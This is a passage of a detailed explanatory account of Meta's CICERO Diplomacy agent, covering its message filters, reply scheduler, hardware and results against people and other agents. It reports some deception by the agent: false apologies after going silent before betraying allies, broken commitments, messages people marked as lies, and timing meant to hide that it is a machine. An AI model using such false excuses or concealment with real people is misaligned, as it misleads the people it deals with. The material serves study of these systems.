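| Wrong numbers | Same method, with a network trained on messages containing numbers from 2 to 18 | 1 | 5% |
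| Wrong negations | Same method, with a network trained on messages containing words like "can't" | 1 | 8% |
| Wrong names | Replace Paris with Picardy, or one power with another | 3 | 1–5% |
| Non sequiturs | Delete one to three earlier messages, so that a real reply no longer fits | 1 | 1% |
| Uninformed messages | Have a network write from a short piece of conversation, without the board | 1 | 18% |
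| Bad reasons | Have the same network finish sentences that end in "because" or "so that" | 1 | 19% |

The program rejects a message if any classifier rates its probability of being nonsense above that classifier's threshold. Together, the classifiers rejected 53% of candidates in the league games. Their individual rejection rates add up to 182%, so a rejected message failed between three and four classifiers on average.

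To set the thresholds, the team tried random combinations on 1,448 messages from 11 development games against people. Experts had labeled 348 of these messages (24%) as nonsense. The chosen combination rejected 63.2% of all the messages, including 90.2% of the nonsense (about 314 messages) and more than half of the sensible messages (about 600). About 6% of the messages that passed were nonsense.

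This tradeoff is reasonable for CICERO because replacing a wrongly rejected message takes only computing time. At this rate, the dialogue model needs an average of 2.7 attempts to produce a message that passes.

The filter did somewhat worse on messages the team had not used to set the thresholds. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it caught 83% of the 96 nonsense messages in a separate set of 362, so it missed about 16.

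Other attempts to detect Diplomacy nonsense also produced many false alarms. Shi and colleagues trained a large classifier directly on their labeled messages. It caught 73% of the nonsense in their test, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. They also tried a method that needs no separate classifier and resembles the lie score used to clean CICERO's training data. It uses the dialogue model to estimate how likely the recipient is to give certain replies, such as "I don't understand your message." A computer search found 2,805 useful replies, which together caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages they flagged were nonsense. One of the best single replies was "that is an excellent idea actually", which a person would be unlikely to choose as a sign of nonsense.

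### Checking a message against the plan

The next filter looks for messages that contradict CICERO's own planned action, which the dialogue model sometimes wrote despite the intent.

The program uses the dialogue-conditional imitation model to estimate the probability of the planned action twice, once from the existing conversation and once with the candidate message added. If the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, the program rejects it.

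In an invented example, CICERO plays Austria and plans to attack Bohemia from Vienna, and the model gives this action a probability of 0.30. A message telling Italy that the army will stay in Vienna might lower the probability to 0.08, so that message fails. A request for Italian support into Bohemia might raise it to 0.55, and a friendly remark about the last turn might leave it at 0.298, so both pass.

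The team tested this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent played against people. Only 20 contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%), or some 18 harmless messages for every contradiction caught. With only 20 contradictions to test on, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The team also used these messages to choose the threshold, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should.

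In the league games, the filter rejected 19% of candidate messages. A Diplomacy expert reviewed its decisions in five self-play games and found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions. The expert still thought the filter improved the dialogue, because many of the rejected messages were bad in other ways or were "generic waffle".

### Messages that reveal too much

A message that matches CICERO's plan can still be a blunder if it tells an opponent where CICERO is about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues call this information leakage. The previous filter can't prevent it, because announcing an attack makes the planned action more likely. They therefore added a filter that estimates how each message would affect CICERO's score.

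The dialogue model writes eight candidates. For each one, the program:

1. adds the candidate to the conversation and calculates a new anchor policy;
2. runs piKL to predict how the recipient would play after reading it;
3. calculates the expected score of CICERO's planned action against that prediction.

The second step keeps the program from overrating requests that the recipient would probably refuse.

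Suppose CICERO plays Germany and plans to move its army from Munich to Burgundy. France can block this by moving its army from Paris to Burgundy at the same time, which produces a standoff. Germany's expected score is 20% if the move succeeds and 14% if France blocks it. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate message to France | Chance that France blocks | Germany's expected score | Result |
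|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests that France attack England | 20% | 18.8% | Kept |
| Asks what England has been saying | 25% | 18.5% | Kept |
| Passes on a rumor about Italy | 30% | 18.2% | Kept |
| Thanks France for its last message | 35% | 17.9% | Kept |
| Asks about France's plans | 40% | 17.6% | Kept |
| Complains about a French fleet near Belgium | 60% | 16.4% | Dropped |
| Asks whether Burgundy will stay empty | 70% | 15.8% | Dropped |
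| Announces the move to Burgundy | 90% | 14.6% | Dropped |

The filter acts only if the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or if the best score is at least 1.1 times the worst. Here the difference is 4.2 points, so the program drops the bottom three and picks one of the other five at random. If the scores had ranged from 17.9% to 18.3%, it would have kept all eight, because differences that small may be errors in the estimates. The 1.1 rule matters when CICERO is doing badly. Scores of 3.0% and 3.3% differ by only 0.3 points, but that is a tenth of what CICERO can still expect to score.

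The team chose these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They wanted to remove the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much, so they decided against always sending the highest-scoring candidate.

This caution seems justified by a test with 127 situations, in which Diplomacy experts compared messages that the filter kept with messages that it dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time and the dropped message 38% of the time. The filter probably helps a little in the minority of situations where it acts.

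When CICERO plans to attack the recipient, this filter and the previous one leave it little to say about the attack. A promise of peace makes the attack look less likely, so the check against the plan will tend to reject it, while the value filter will tend to reject a warning. The messages that pass both are likely to be about something else. (Whether leaving out the attack is deceptive is a separate question.)

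### Word lists and simple rules

The remaining filters are much simpler. The team applied them to 1,330 unfiltered messages that the dialogue model had written in situations from the first 15 league games, and about 84.5% passed them all.

The rule against short messages rejected the most messages, 10.0%. It blocks a message of fewer than 20 characters if it is the first to that recipient in the turn or follows another message that short. CICERO can therefore answer "ok" after a long message, but it can't send several such replies in a row. Another rule, which rejected 3.8%, blocks exact repeats of messages from the same turn. Both rules are meant to stop the feedback loops described earlier.

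A filter blocks messages containing any of roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", that relate to subjects CICERO has no information about. This removed 0.8% of the messages. Other checks removed another 1.1% for reasons such as containing a web address or imitating the website's automatic notices.

The team built its own list of offensive words because ordinary detection software would not work well in a game where people routinely discuss attacking and stabbing each other. It started from a public list and added insults found in the human games. It also prompted the dialogue model with phrases like "He's such a..." after an aggressive message, to see which insults it would produce. The list blocked only four of the 1,330 messages. The dialogue model seldom produced offensive messages in normal play, though people could easily get it to do so.

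### The risk of bland messages

Vague messages are the least likely to contain mistakes. "Ok" is almost never wrong, but the classifiers could reject a detailed proposal for three units for many reasons. Because they rejected more than half of all candidate messages, even a slight bias toward vague ones could have made CICERO a dull and unhelpful ally.

The team looked for this effect in the labeled messages. Filtering with the classifiers reduced the median message length by 7.3%. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the median fell by only 1.7%, which suggests that the classifiers let through a larger share of very short messages but had little effect on the length of the rest. The team also measured the share of remaining messages that contained numbers or game terms such as "fleet" and "London". Most classifiers barely changed this share, but those trained on wrong names lowered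 it. They had probably learned to treat names in general as a sign of a bad message, because every damaged message in their training data contained a name.

Classifiers trained on messages with refilled blanks mostly did well on both measures. A refilled message has about the same length and structure as the original, so a classifier can't identify it by its length or detail alone. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a very improbable word, left messages that were shorter and less specific.

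Length and vocabulary are rough measures, since a long message full of place names can still propose nothing useful. But the other filters partly counteracted any preference for bland messages. The rule on short messages blocked many of them, and the check against the plan removed some vague ones. Games against other programs can't show whether the filters helped overall, because those programs hardly reacted to nonsense.

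### A contradiction that got through

Bakhtin and colleagues published one failure from a game in which CICERO played Austria and a member of the team played Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move its army in Venice to Piedmont and its army in Apulia to Venice. Italy replied that it was planning to do so. Later, CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead. Italy protested that CICERO had suggested the move, but agreed to hold and offered support into the Aegean Sea. CICERO accepted the support and wrote that all was well, without acknowledging the contradiction.

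Meta AI used the same exchange to show that the filters were not perfect. Most of them were not designed to catch this kind of mistake. The message was about Italy's orders, but the check against the plan covers only CICERO's orders. The value filter might even have favored the message, if an Italian army holding in Venice was better for Austria. Only the classifiers could have compared the message with the earlier request, and on its own it was a sensible message for Austria to send.

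## Deciding when to write and to whom

A Diplomacy player in a blitz game has five minutes for six private conversations and can write in any of them at any moment. Unlike a chess program, which moves when its turn comes, CICERO therefore has to choose when to write and to whom. A sensible message can still do harm if CICERO should have stayed silent, and it is useless after the deadline.

Brown and colleagues saw risks in writing too little and in writing too much. An agent that rarely starts conversations or answers messages will gain few allies. If it writes constantly, its conversations stop resembling those in its training data, and the dialogue model is more likely to produce nonsense. An unnatural rhythm could also reveal that the agent is a machine. CICERO also doesn't need to answer every message. It should reply to a useful proposal from Italy to exchange supports, but it may do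 better to ignore an insult or a third request for the same bad move.

CICERO's message scheduler handles decisions about when to write and to whom. It learned both whether and when to write from human messages, but in the league games CICERO used it only to decide whether to write.

### Learning from human pauses

The team built the scheduler's training examples from message times in the webDiplomacy data. Every message a player sends or receives counts as an event, and the program measures the time since that player's previous event. For each of the six possible recipients, it records an exact wait, a minimum wait or "never".

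Suppose Austria writes to Italy 20 seconds after its previous event. Italy answers 40 seconds later, and 10 seconds after that, Austria writes to Germany. Austria then sends and receives nothing more that turn. This gives the scheduler the following examples of how long Austria waits before writing to each player:

| Event | Italy | Germany | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria writes to Italy after 20 seconds | exactly 20 s | at least 20 s | at least 20 s |
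| Italy writes to Austria after 40 seconds | at least 40 s | at least 40 s | at least 40 s |
| Austria writes to Germany after 10 seconds | at least 10 s | exactly 10 s | at least 10 s |
| No more messages | never | never | never |

Three events and the silence after them produce 24 examples. Only two are exact waits, while sixteen are minimum waits and six are "never".

The minimum waits are necessary because a message interrupts the other waits, and the team cannot observe how long they would have lasted without it. When Austria wrote to Italy after 20 seconds, it may have been about to write to Germany as well, or it may have had nothing to say to Germany. The data show only that it had not written to Germany yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. If the team had kept only the exact waits, the scheduler would have learned to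 predict waits that were too short, because another message is more likely to interrupt a long wait than a short one.

The scheduler gives a probability to each waiting time on its list and to "never". In this example, both the list and the probabilities are invented:

| Wait before writing to Italy | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s | 160 s | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

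Training minimizes this loss:

loss = −ln(sum of the probabilities of all categories that fit the example)

If Austria waited exactly 20 seconds, only one category fits, and the loss is −ln 0.15, or 1.90. If Austria never wrote again, the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If Austria waited at least 40 seconds, the last four categories all fit. Their probabilities add up to 0.75, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. Training on this last example makes the two shortest waits less likely without indicating which of the other four is right.

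The "never" examples include both players who stopped writing because they had nothing more to say and players who probably stopped because the turn ended.

### Drawing a waiting time for each player

Six copies of the scheduler run in parallel, one for each possible recipient. In the original design, each copy draws a category at random according to its predicted probabilities. Suppose CICERO plays Austria and draws 20 seconds for Italy, 80 seconds for Germany and "never" for everyone else. If nothing happens in the meantime, it writes to Italy after 20 seconds.

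Even after drawing "never", the program draws again when the board changes or when CICERO sends or receives a message. An incoming message leads to a new draw only for its sender, so a message from Italy doesn't lead to new draws for the other five players. The team set this limit to save computing time and keep the six copies separate, although in the training examples every incoming message restarts the count for all six players.

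This makes CICERO slower to pass on news. If Italy warned a human Austria that Germany was about to attack, Austria might write to Russia at once to ask for help. CICERO, in the same position, would keep the time it had already drawn for its next message to Russia until some other event replaced it.

### The fixed delay

The predicted waiting times did not work well in practice because the webDiplomacy data did not include when turns began and ended. The team could calculate the time between two messages, but only roughly estimate how much of the turn was left when a player wrote. The scheduler could therefore learn that people often take a minute to answer, but it had little chance to learn that they hurry when only 30 seconds remain.

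As a result, it often scheduled messages too close to the deadline for the recipient to respond, or even after it. This is a serious fault in a game that depends on exact joint orders. If Austria asks for support into Bohemia with three seconds left, Italy has no time to agree, so Austria must either risk a failed attack or not attack.

The team dealt with this by running the scheduler in what it called binary mode. The program checks only whether the scheduler predicts a message at all. It ignores the predicted wait and uses the fixed delay of 15 seconds or the computing time, whichever is longer. For example, CICERO holds a message that is ready after 11 seconds for another four, but sends one that takes 26 seconds as soon as it is ready.

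This rule leaves more time for replies, but it gives predicted waits of 10 and 160 seconds the same delay. CICERO therefore cannot hold back on purpose, for instance to hear from Germany before answering Italy. The minimum delay also does not depend on a message's length. A person would have to type 160 words a minute to write a 40-word message in 15 seconds.

A fixed delay of 15 seconds would make much less sense in slower games. Emily Dinan, answering for MetaAI_Official, said the team had originally planned to play games with 24-hour turns. It switched to five-minute turns because a single slow game can take months and the team could not have collected enough of them. Her colleague Andrew Goff said that an AI that answered within five minutes at any hour "would not feel right at all", and that slower formats would need extra steps to prevent this.

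A much simpler method can also produce a fairly human rhythm. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) had a language model play Mafia, a game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the group votes out suspects after discussing them in a shared chat. The agent first asks the language model whether to speak, then what to say. The first prompt encourages the agent to speak if it has sent less than its equal share of the messages, and tells it to listen if it has sent more. Before posting a message, the agent waits one second per word to imitate typing.

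Over 21 games, this agent sent an average of 4.3 messages per discussion round, compared with 4.5 for human players. The gaps between its messages were also similar to those between human messages, but varied less. Eckhaus and colleagues achieved this without training a model on human waiting times. However, their agent had only one conversation to follow and did not have to run a planner before each message. They cite CICERO as a system that acts in predefined turns, which is true of its orders but not of its messages.

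### Deciding whether to reply

With the waiting times gone, the scheduler's most important output was the probability of "never". The team set a threshold of 0.75, and CICERO has to reply to a message whenever this probability is below it. If the team had continued to draw at random, CICERO would have ignored a message 40% of the time when the probability was 0.40.

The threshold strongly favors replying. CICERO always answers a message even if the scheduler estimates a 70% chance that a person would stay silent. It ignores a message only when the scheduler is fairly confident that a person would ignore it.

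The team chose the threshold using 59 situations in which a player had just received a message. Annotators decided whether the player should reply or ignore it, and with a threshold of 0.75 the scheduler agreed with them in 54 of the 59 cases (92%). This is a good result, but the team measured accuracy on the same situations it used to choose the threshold. The sample is also small, so even without that problem, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The test covered only replies, so it doesn't measure how well the scheduler chooses when to start a conversation.

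### Two rules for starting conversations

CICERO needed more help with starting conversations. In the webDiplomacy data, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Brown and colleagues concluded that a scheduler trained to imitate all players would send too few messages and miss important chances to coordinate. The scheduler also had no access to CICERO's plans.

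The team therefore added two rules that can make CICERO write even if the scheduler would not:

1. In the first two game years, CICERO tries to send every other player at least one message at the start of each turn.
2. On any turn, CICERO tries to send a player at least one message if its initial plan has either of them supporting or convoying the other's units, or has both attacking the same opponent.

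The first rule applied to 25.5% of turns in the league games, since two years are a quarter of a full game and CICERO was almost never eliminated early. It covers four negotiation turns and six recipients, so it requires at least 24 messages, or about 18% of the roughly 130 that CICERO sent per game. CICERO would have sent some of these without the rule. It also tended to write longer messages in these two years than later.

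After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one other player on 65.5% of turns, or about eight of the remaining twelve in a full game. But it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages CICERO sent in those later years. The scheduler was therefore responsible for most of them, and the rule mainly ensured that CICERO contacted the players its plan depended on.

The second rule depends on the plan CICERO makes before anyone has written to it that turn. If the need for Italian support arises only after a conversation with Russia, this rule does not make CICERO write to Italy. The scheduler still might, but it does not take the new plan into account either.

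The comparison with top players is a reasonable basis for making CICERO more talkative, but it does not show that sending more messages helps a player win. Strong players may write more because they are more committed to the game, or because they are doing well and other players want to work with them. The content of their messages may also matter more than how many they send.

### Keeping up with five-minute turns

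CICERO could write often only because the team reduced the time it needed for each message. Generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the length of the earlier conversation and how many units CICERO and the recipient controlled. CICERO sent most of its replies within 15 to 30 seconds.

To reach this speed, the team used a separate machine for each of the six recipients and a seventh to update CICERO's orders during the conversations. Each machine had 80 processor cores and eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs), so it could generate several candidate messages or evaluate many positions in parallel.

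Seven machines with eight GPUs each make 56 GPUs. The same figure appears in *Bots are broken tonight*, a thread that the user ShipOfTheseus started on webDiplomacy's forum in 2023. In it, the site's developer, Kestas, cited an interview in which Noam Brown said that just running CICERO took 56 GPUs. Kestas had hoped that only training needed that many. He later got an unmodified copy of CICERO to barely fit in the memory of a single new graphics card, and it wrote a message from Turkey to Russia proposing a prearranged standoff in the Black Sea.

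CICERO needed most of its hardware to write messages quickly. If the work divides evenly, a message that takes 10 to 30 seconds on eight GPUs would take 80 to 240 seconds on one. At the slower end, a single message would use up most of a blitz turn, leaving little time to write to the five other players. Kestas expected that his site could offer CICERO only in slow games, with a limit on the number of messages.

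Even on the faster machines, messages in blitz games often arrived faster than CICERO could write its own. According to Brown and colleagues, CICERO might never have sent a message if every new one had interrupted it, so only messages from the player it was writing to could do so.

A rough calculation shows how much this helped. CICERO received about 160 messages per game, which is ten per turn, or one every 30 seconds. If they arrived at random times and any of them could interrupt a reply, a reply that took 20 seconds to write would have about a 51% chance of being finished. In a busy turn with a message every 10 seconds, the chance would be only 14%. If only the recipient's messages could interrupt the reply, and all six other players sent messages equally often, the chances would rise to about 89% at the average rate and 72% in the busy turn.

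Each of the six machines did its own planning, so two of them could briefly work from different plans. CICERO could then tell Italy about one set of moves and Germany about another.

CICERO also saved time by reusing earlier work. When it sent several messages in a row without receiving any, it kept the same intent. When it had already written that turn and new messages had come in, it kept its existing list of likely actions and added ten more samples for itself and for each player who had written since its last message. It then recalculated how likely all the actions were given the new conversation.

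### The effect of writing more

In simulated games run by Brown and colleagues, a fixed delay made CICERO send about four times as many messages. In the ordinary version, the agents used the scheduler's predicted waiting times. In the version with "talkative heuristics", as the team called them, the program still calculated a waiting time but replaced it with 15 seconds if the message was due to go out that turn.

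Shorter waits let an agent send more messages. An agent that waits a minute between messages to the same player can send five in a five-minute turn, while one that waits 15 seconds can send 20. Shorter waits also leave less time for another event to cancel a message the agent was about to send.

The table compares average scores with and without the fixed delay. An equal share is 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Predicted waiting times | Fixed delay |
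|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | Imitation agents | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | Imitation agents | 35.5% | 52.0% |
| Imitation agent | Imitation agents | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | CICERO | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Against imitation agents, the fixed delay raised CICERO's score by more than 18 points, much more than better value estimates did. It also helped an agent with no planner, so the benefit did not depend on good plans or carefully chosen proposals. An imitation agent that sent no messages scored only 1.1% against six that sent them.

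The fixed delay made little or no difference for either agent in games against six copies of CICERO. CICERO's planner also weighs a sender's interests, whereas imitation agents become friendlier to almost anyone who writes often.

People probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of opponent. They may warm to a player who keeps in touch, but they can also notice when the messages are empty or annoying. The league games do not show how much the fixed delay helped against people, because CICERO used it in all 40 games. The best evidence is still the habits of top players, though it leaves cause and effect uncertain.

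In other games, talking more can be a disadvantage. In the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues studied, the group most often voted out the players who had sent the most messages that round. Everyone in Mafia reads the same chat and looks for someone to suspect. In Diplomacy, each conversation is private, so Italy, for example, can't see how many messages CICERO is sending to the other five players.

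## Results against people and against other agents

The blitz league on webDiplomacy was the main test of the complete agent. CICERO played 40 games there against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the score, and its opponents averaged 12.4%.

CICERO's score of 25.8% and its opponents' average of 12.4% are one result, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%. The other six players must average (100 − 25.8) / 6, or 12.4%. An equal share would be 14.3%, and any score above 25% is more than double the opponents' average.

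### What "top 10%" means

Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The supplement lists 83 participants, including CICERO, and 37 of them played only once. CICERO came fourth among the other 46, which puts it in the top 9%. It came tenth on the full list, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and one very good game is enough for a high average.

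These are the top five among participants with at least two games:

| Participant | Games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 11 | 35.1% |
| Person | 4 | 30.4% |
| Person | 2 | 27.5% |
| CICERO | 40 | 25.8% |
| Person | 6 | 24.5% |

CICERO came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, more than nine points behind the person in first place. That gap could easily be luck. Judging by the margins of error in Meta's simulated games, CICERO's score had a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. If league scores varied as much, the standard error would be about 4.5 points for an average over 40 games and about 8.5 for an average over 11. CICERO was therefore clearly better than the average participant, but the league results don't show whether it was better or worse than the best regular player.

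CICERO also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league. This is weaker evidence because participants could play up to six games and only their best three counted, which favored those who played more. Someone with scores of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% would get a tournament score of 30%, despite averaging 17.5%. Participants who played only three games could not drop any of them. Only six of the 21 played five or more.

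The league score alone does not show that CICERO negotiated well. The two versions of Diplodocus, an agent that cannot write messages, averaged 26% and 27% against people in games without dialogue. Most of CICERO's score may have come from its tactics, with its messages only keeping it from falling behind opponents who could talk.

### Coordination before and after talking

Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect of dialogue more directly by comparing the orders CICERO submitted in the league with those it would have submitted at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it. They also calculated what Diplodocus would have ordered in the same positions. The table gives the average number of supports between different players per game.

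| Orders | Supports given | Supports given to a move | Effective supports | Coordinated supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, after talking | 6.88 | 4.08 | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| CICERO, before talking | 5.78 | 3.55 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Diplodocus | 7.38 | 3.63 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Human players | 6.92 | 4.80 | 1.72 | 3.51 |

A support is effective if the turn would have ended differently without it. It is coordinated if the supported unit made the supported move. The last two columns include supports the player received as well as those it gave.

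Diplodocus would have given the most supports, but the fewest that matched what the other player did. Talking raised CICERO's coordinated supports by a quarter and its effective supports by a third. The increase in coordinated supports closed only a little more than a third of the gap between CICERO's opening plans and the human players. The remaining gap is more notable because CICERO probably had more units than the average opponent, and so more chances to coordinate.

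The comparison exaggerates the benefit of talking because the other players chose their orders after talking with CICERO, so its earlier plans fit those orders less well than its final ones. But it also hides some of the benefit, because the plans at the start of a turn already reflected conversations from earlier turns.

Half an extra coordinated support per game may not sound like much, but one supported attack can win a center.

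In a test game against a member of the CICERO team, the agent changed its opponent's mind. CICERO played France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. CICERO suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey objected that these were impossible targets, so CICERO named two moves that would prepare an attack on Rome, and Turkey agreed. The team chose this example to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often CICERO persuaded other players.

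Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who worked on CICERO, recalls that its apologies helped it keep allies (quoted in Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). When CICERO was about to do something an ally would dislike, its filters often rejected every candidate message, so it stopped writing. On the next turn it would often apologize, saying that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. He says the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly on the same player. The ally often forgave the move and kept cooperating, and by then CICERO was in a much better position. This is one team member's recollection, not a count, of an effect that the table of supports cannot measure.

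### One agent against six

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran simulated games, each with one agent of one kind against six of another. The single agent played each of the seven powers 40 times, for a total of 280 games per pairing. The six opponents were either copies of CICERO or imitation agents, which have no planner and draw both their orders and their intents from models of what strong human players do. Running six copies of CICERO takes a lot of computing power, so the team tested fewer versions against them.

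| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| CICERO without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| CICERO, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
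| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

Most of the margins of error are between one and two points. CICERO did far better than an imitation agent against both kinds of opponent, so the planner clearly helped.

Against imitation agents, CICERO lost more than half its score when it could not write messages, and an imitation agent lost nearly all of its score under the same restriction. These results alone might suggest that CICERO owed most of its success to negotiation.

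The second and third rows make that conclusion doubtful. CICERO scored three to four points higher both when it sent messages without checking them for nonsense and when the team also removed its intents and other filters. These gains could be due to chance, but they give no sign that better messages helped. Yet experts who read the messages had found that intents made them more consistent with CICERO's plans and that the filters caught most of the nonsense.

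### Why nonsense did no harm

Imitation agents act more favorably toward players who message them often because, in the human games, players who write to each other a lot are usually allies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy attacked Austria on 30% of the turns when Austria wrote once and on 5% of the turns when Austria wrote eight times. Austria wrote eight times because the two were already allies and had a joint plan to discuss. An imitation agent playing Italy learns the pattern but not the reason, so eight friendly messages from any player tend to make it behave like an ally. Russia's false thanks misled the imitation model in the same way.

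Without filters, CICERO sent more messages because it did not have to spend time replacing rejected ones. When Bakhtin and colleagues plotted each version's score against the number of messages it sent, message count accounted for almost all of the differences in score, and the content of the messages had no visible effect. They concluded that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to test changes to a dialogue system.

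The 18 points that CICERO lost by staying silent therefore mainly reflect how much imitation agents reward contact of any kind. A person who received eight nonsense messages would react differently.

Copies of CICERO are harder to persuade. The version that neither wrote messages nor used incoming ones lost 3.8 points, about a quarter of an equal share, when it played against six copies. Communication mattered in these games, but the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from not writing messages and how much from ignoring incoming ones.

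### Copies of CICERO with different messages

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, researchers outside Meta varied the messages and kept everything else the same. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could communicate and the other four played in silence. The three communicated in one of these ways, with 60 games for each:

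- They used CICERO's ordinary messages.
- They could send only messages about game actions, such as a move or an alliance. A language program called a parser identified these.
- They sent random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year.

Each game stopped after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of communication per turn. The researchers used a linear regression to estimate how many supply centers each kind of message and each power was worth.

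Messages about game actions performed best. Players who used them finished with 0.2 more centers than players who sent random messages, with a 95% interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. The choice of power made a much larger difference. Players finished with 2.8 more centers as France than as Russia, the median power, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.6.

The 0.2 centers are a gain over sending random messages, so they don't measure the value of talking over staying silent. A random message that some earlier Austria sent to Italy in the same year may well be a friendly greeting or a reasonable proposal, so it could have some of the same effect as a real one. The interval is also wide. A gain of 0.9 centers would be almost a fifth of the 4.9 that the average player has in a full game.

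Meta's simulations are compatible with this result. The silent version of CICERO, which ignored the messages it received, scored 10.5% against six normal copies. That is roughly 0.7 centers below an equal share, assuming the other six had equal numbers of centers. The loss falls within the outside study's interval, although the two experiments made different comparisons. Both groups' results suggest that the content of messages makes little difference among copies of CICERO. Meta found no benefit from intents and filters, and the outside researchers found no clear benefit from real messages over random ones.

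Copies of CICERO share a value function and a model of human habits, so they can often choose matching moves without discussing them, while people may need to ask each other.

### Two dozen games with people

In the same study, people then played 24 games against CICERO. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid each at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game and CICERO filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 CICERO seats. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they would face a machine, which Meta had not done in the league.

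CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* takes this as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But CICERO held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Twenty wins is more than luck would easily explain, but much less impressive than it would be if each game had pitted one CICERO against six people.

The average number of centers at the end of the game is better evidence, because it compares people and CICERO in the same role.

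| Power | People | CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

CICERO did better than people with every power. Weighting each power equally, it averaged 6.0 centers and people averaged 3.3. The study suggests that people came closest to CICERO when playing powers that need careful coordination, such as Italy. That may be true, but people played France only 14 times and England only five times, so the differences between powers are not very reliable. In addition, most of each person's neighbors were copies of CICERO, whose shared expectations may have helped them cooperate more easily.

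### Persuasion and broken commitments

The study measured persuasion by how often players changed their planned moves at someone's suggestion. It also counted broken commitments, where a player said they would make a move but did not order it, whether or not they meant to deceive.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) |
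| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people were about twice as successful as CICERO at persuading other people. CICERO partly made up for this by sending more messages, about 205 per seat compared with 107 for people. By a rough calculation from these rates, CICERO persuaded each person it faced 0.22 times per game, while people persuaded each other 0.27 times.

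CICERO's lower success rate may not be due entirely to its messages. The players knew a machine was in the game, and they may have dismissed suggestions they would have accepted from a person. In the league, players had no such reason to be suspicious.

The human players in these games marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people, although CICERO broke its commitments only about half as often as people did with each other. They were poor at spotting lies in general. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, only five were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies.

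The counts of broken commitments are approximate because a program produced them by comparing messages with final orders. In 4,792 messages that experts checked, the program found 20 of the 28 broken commitments and raised 19 false alarms. It checks only for specific moves, so it misses false promises of alliance, as when a human playing Italy accepted Turkey's offer to work together and then deceived Turkey. The program for detecting persuasion was more reliable, and about 81% of the cases it found were correct.

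### How often people identified CICERO

Players in the study also guessed which of their opponents were CICERO. Their guesses received an F-score out of 1, which combines the share of guesses that were correct with the share of CICERO agents they found. The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. People facing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played it before did better.

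*More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that people can reliably identify CICERO. Its F-scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO. Someone who accused all six opponents of being CICERO would have found every CICERO and been correct in about two thirds of the accusations. The F-score would then be about 0.8, if the study calculated it in the usual way with CICERO as the category to find. The scores rose as the game went on, which could mean that players learned to recognize CICERO or just that they accused more opponents.

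The players were not very confident that they could identify the machines. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all of them and 33% disagreed. Players also found CICERO a less satisfying partner than a person. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with it, compared with 31% who said the same of other players, and only 14% enjoyed talking with it.

### What talking contributed

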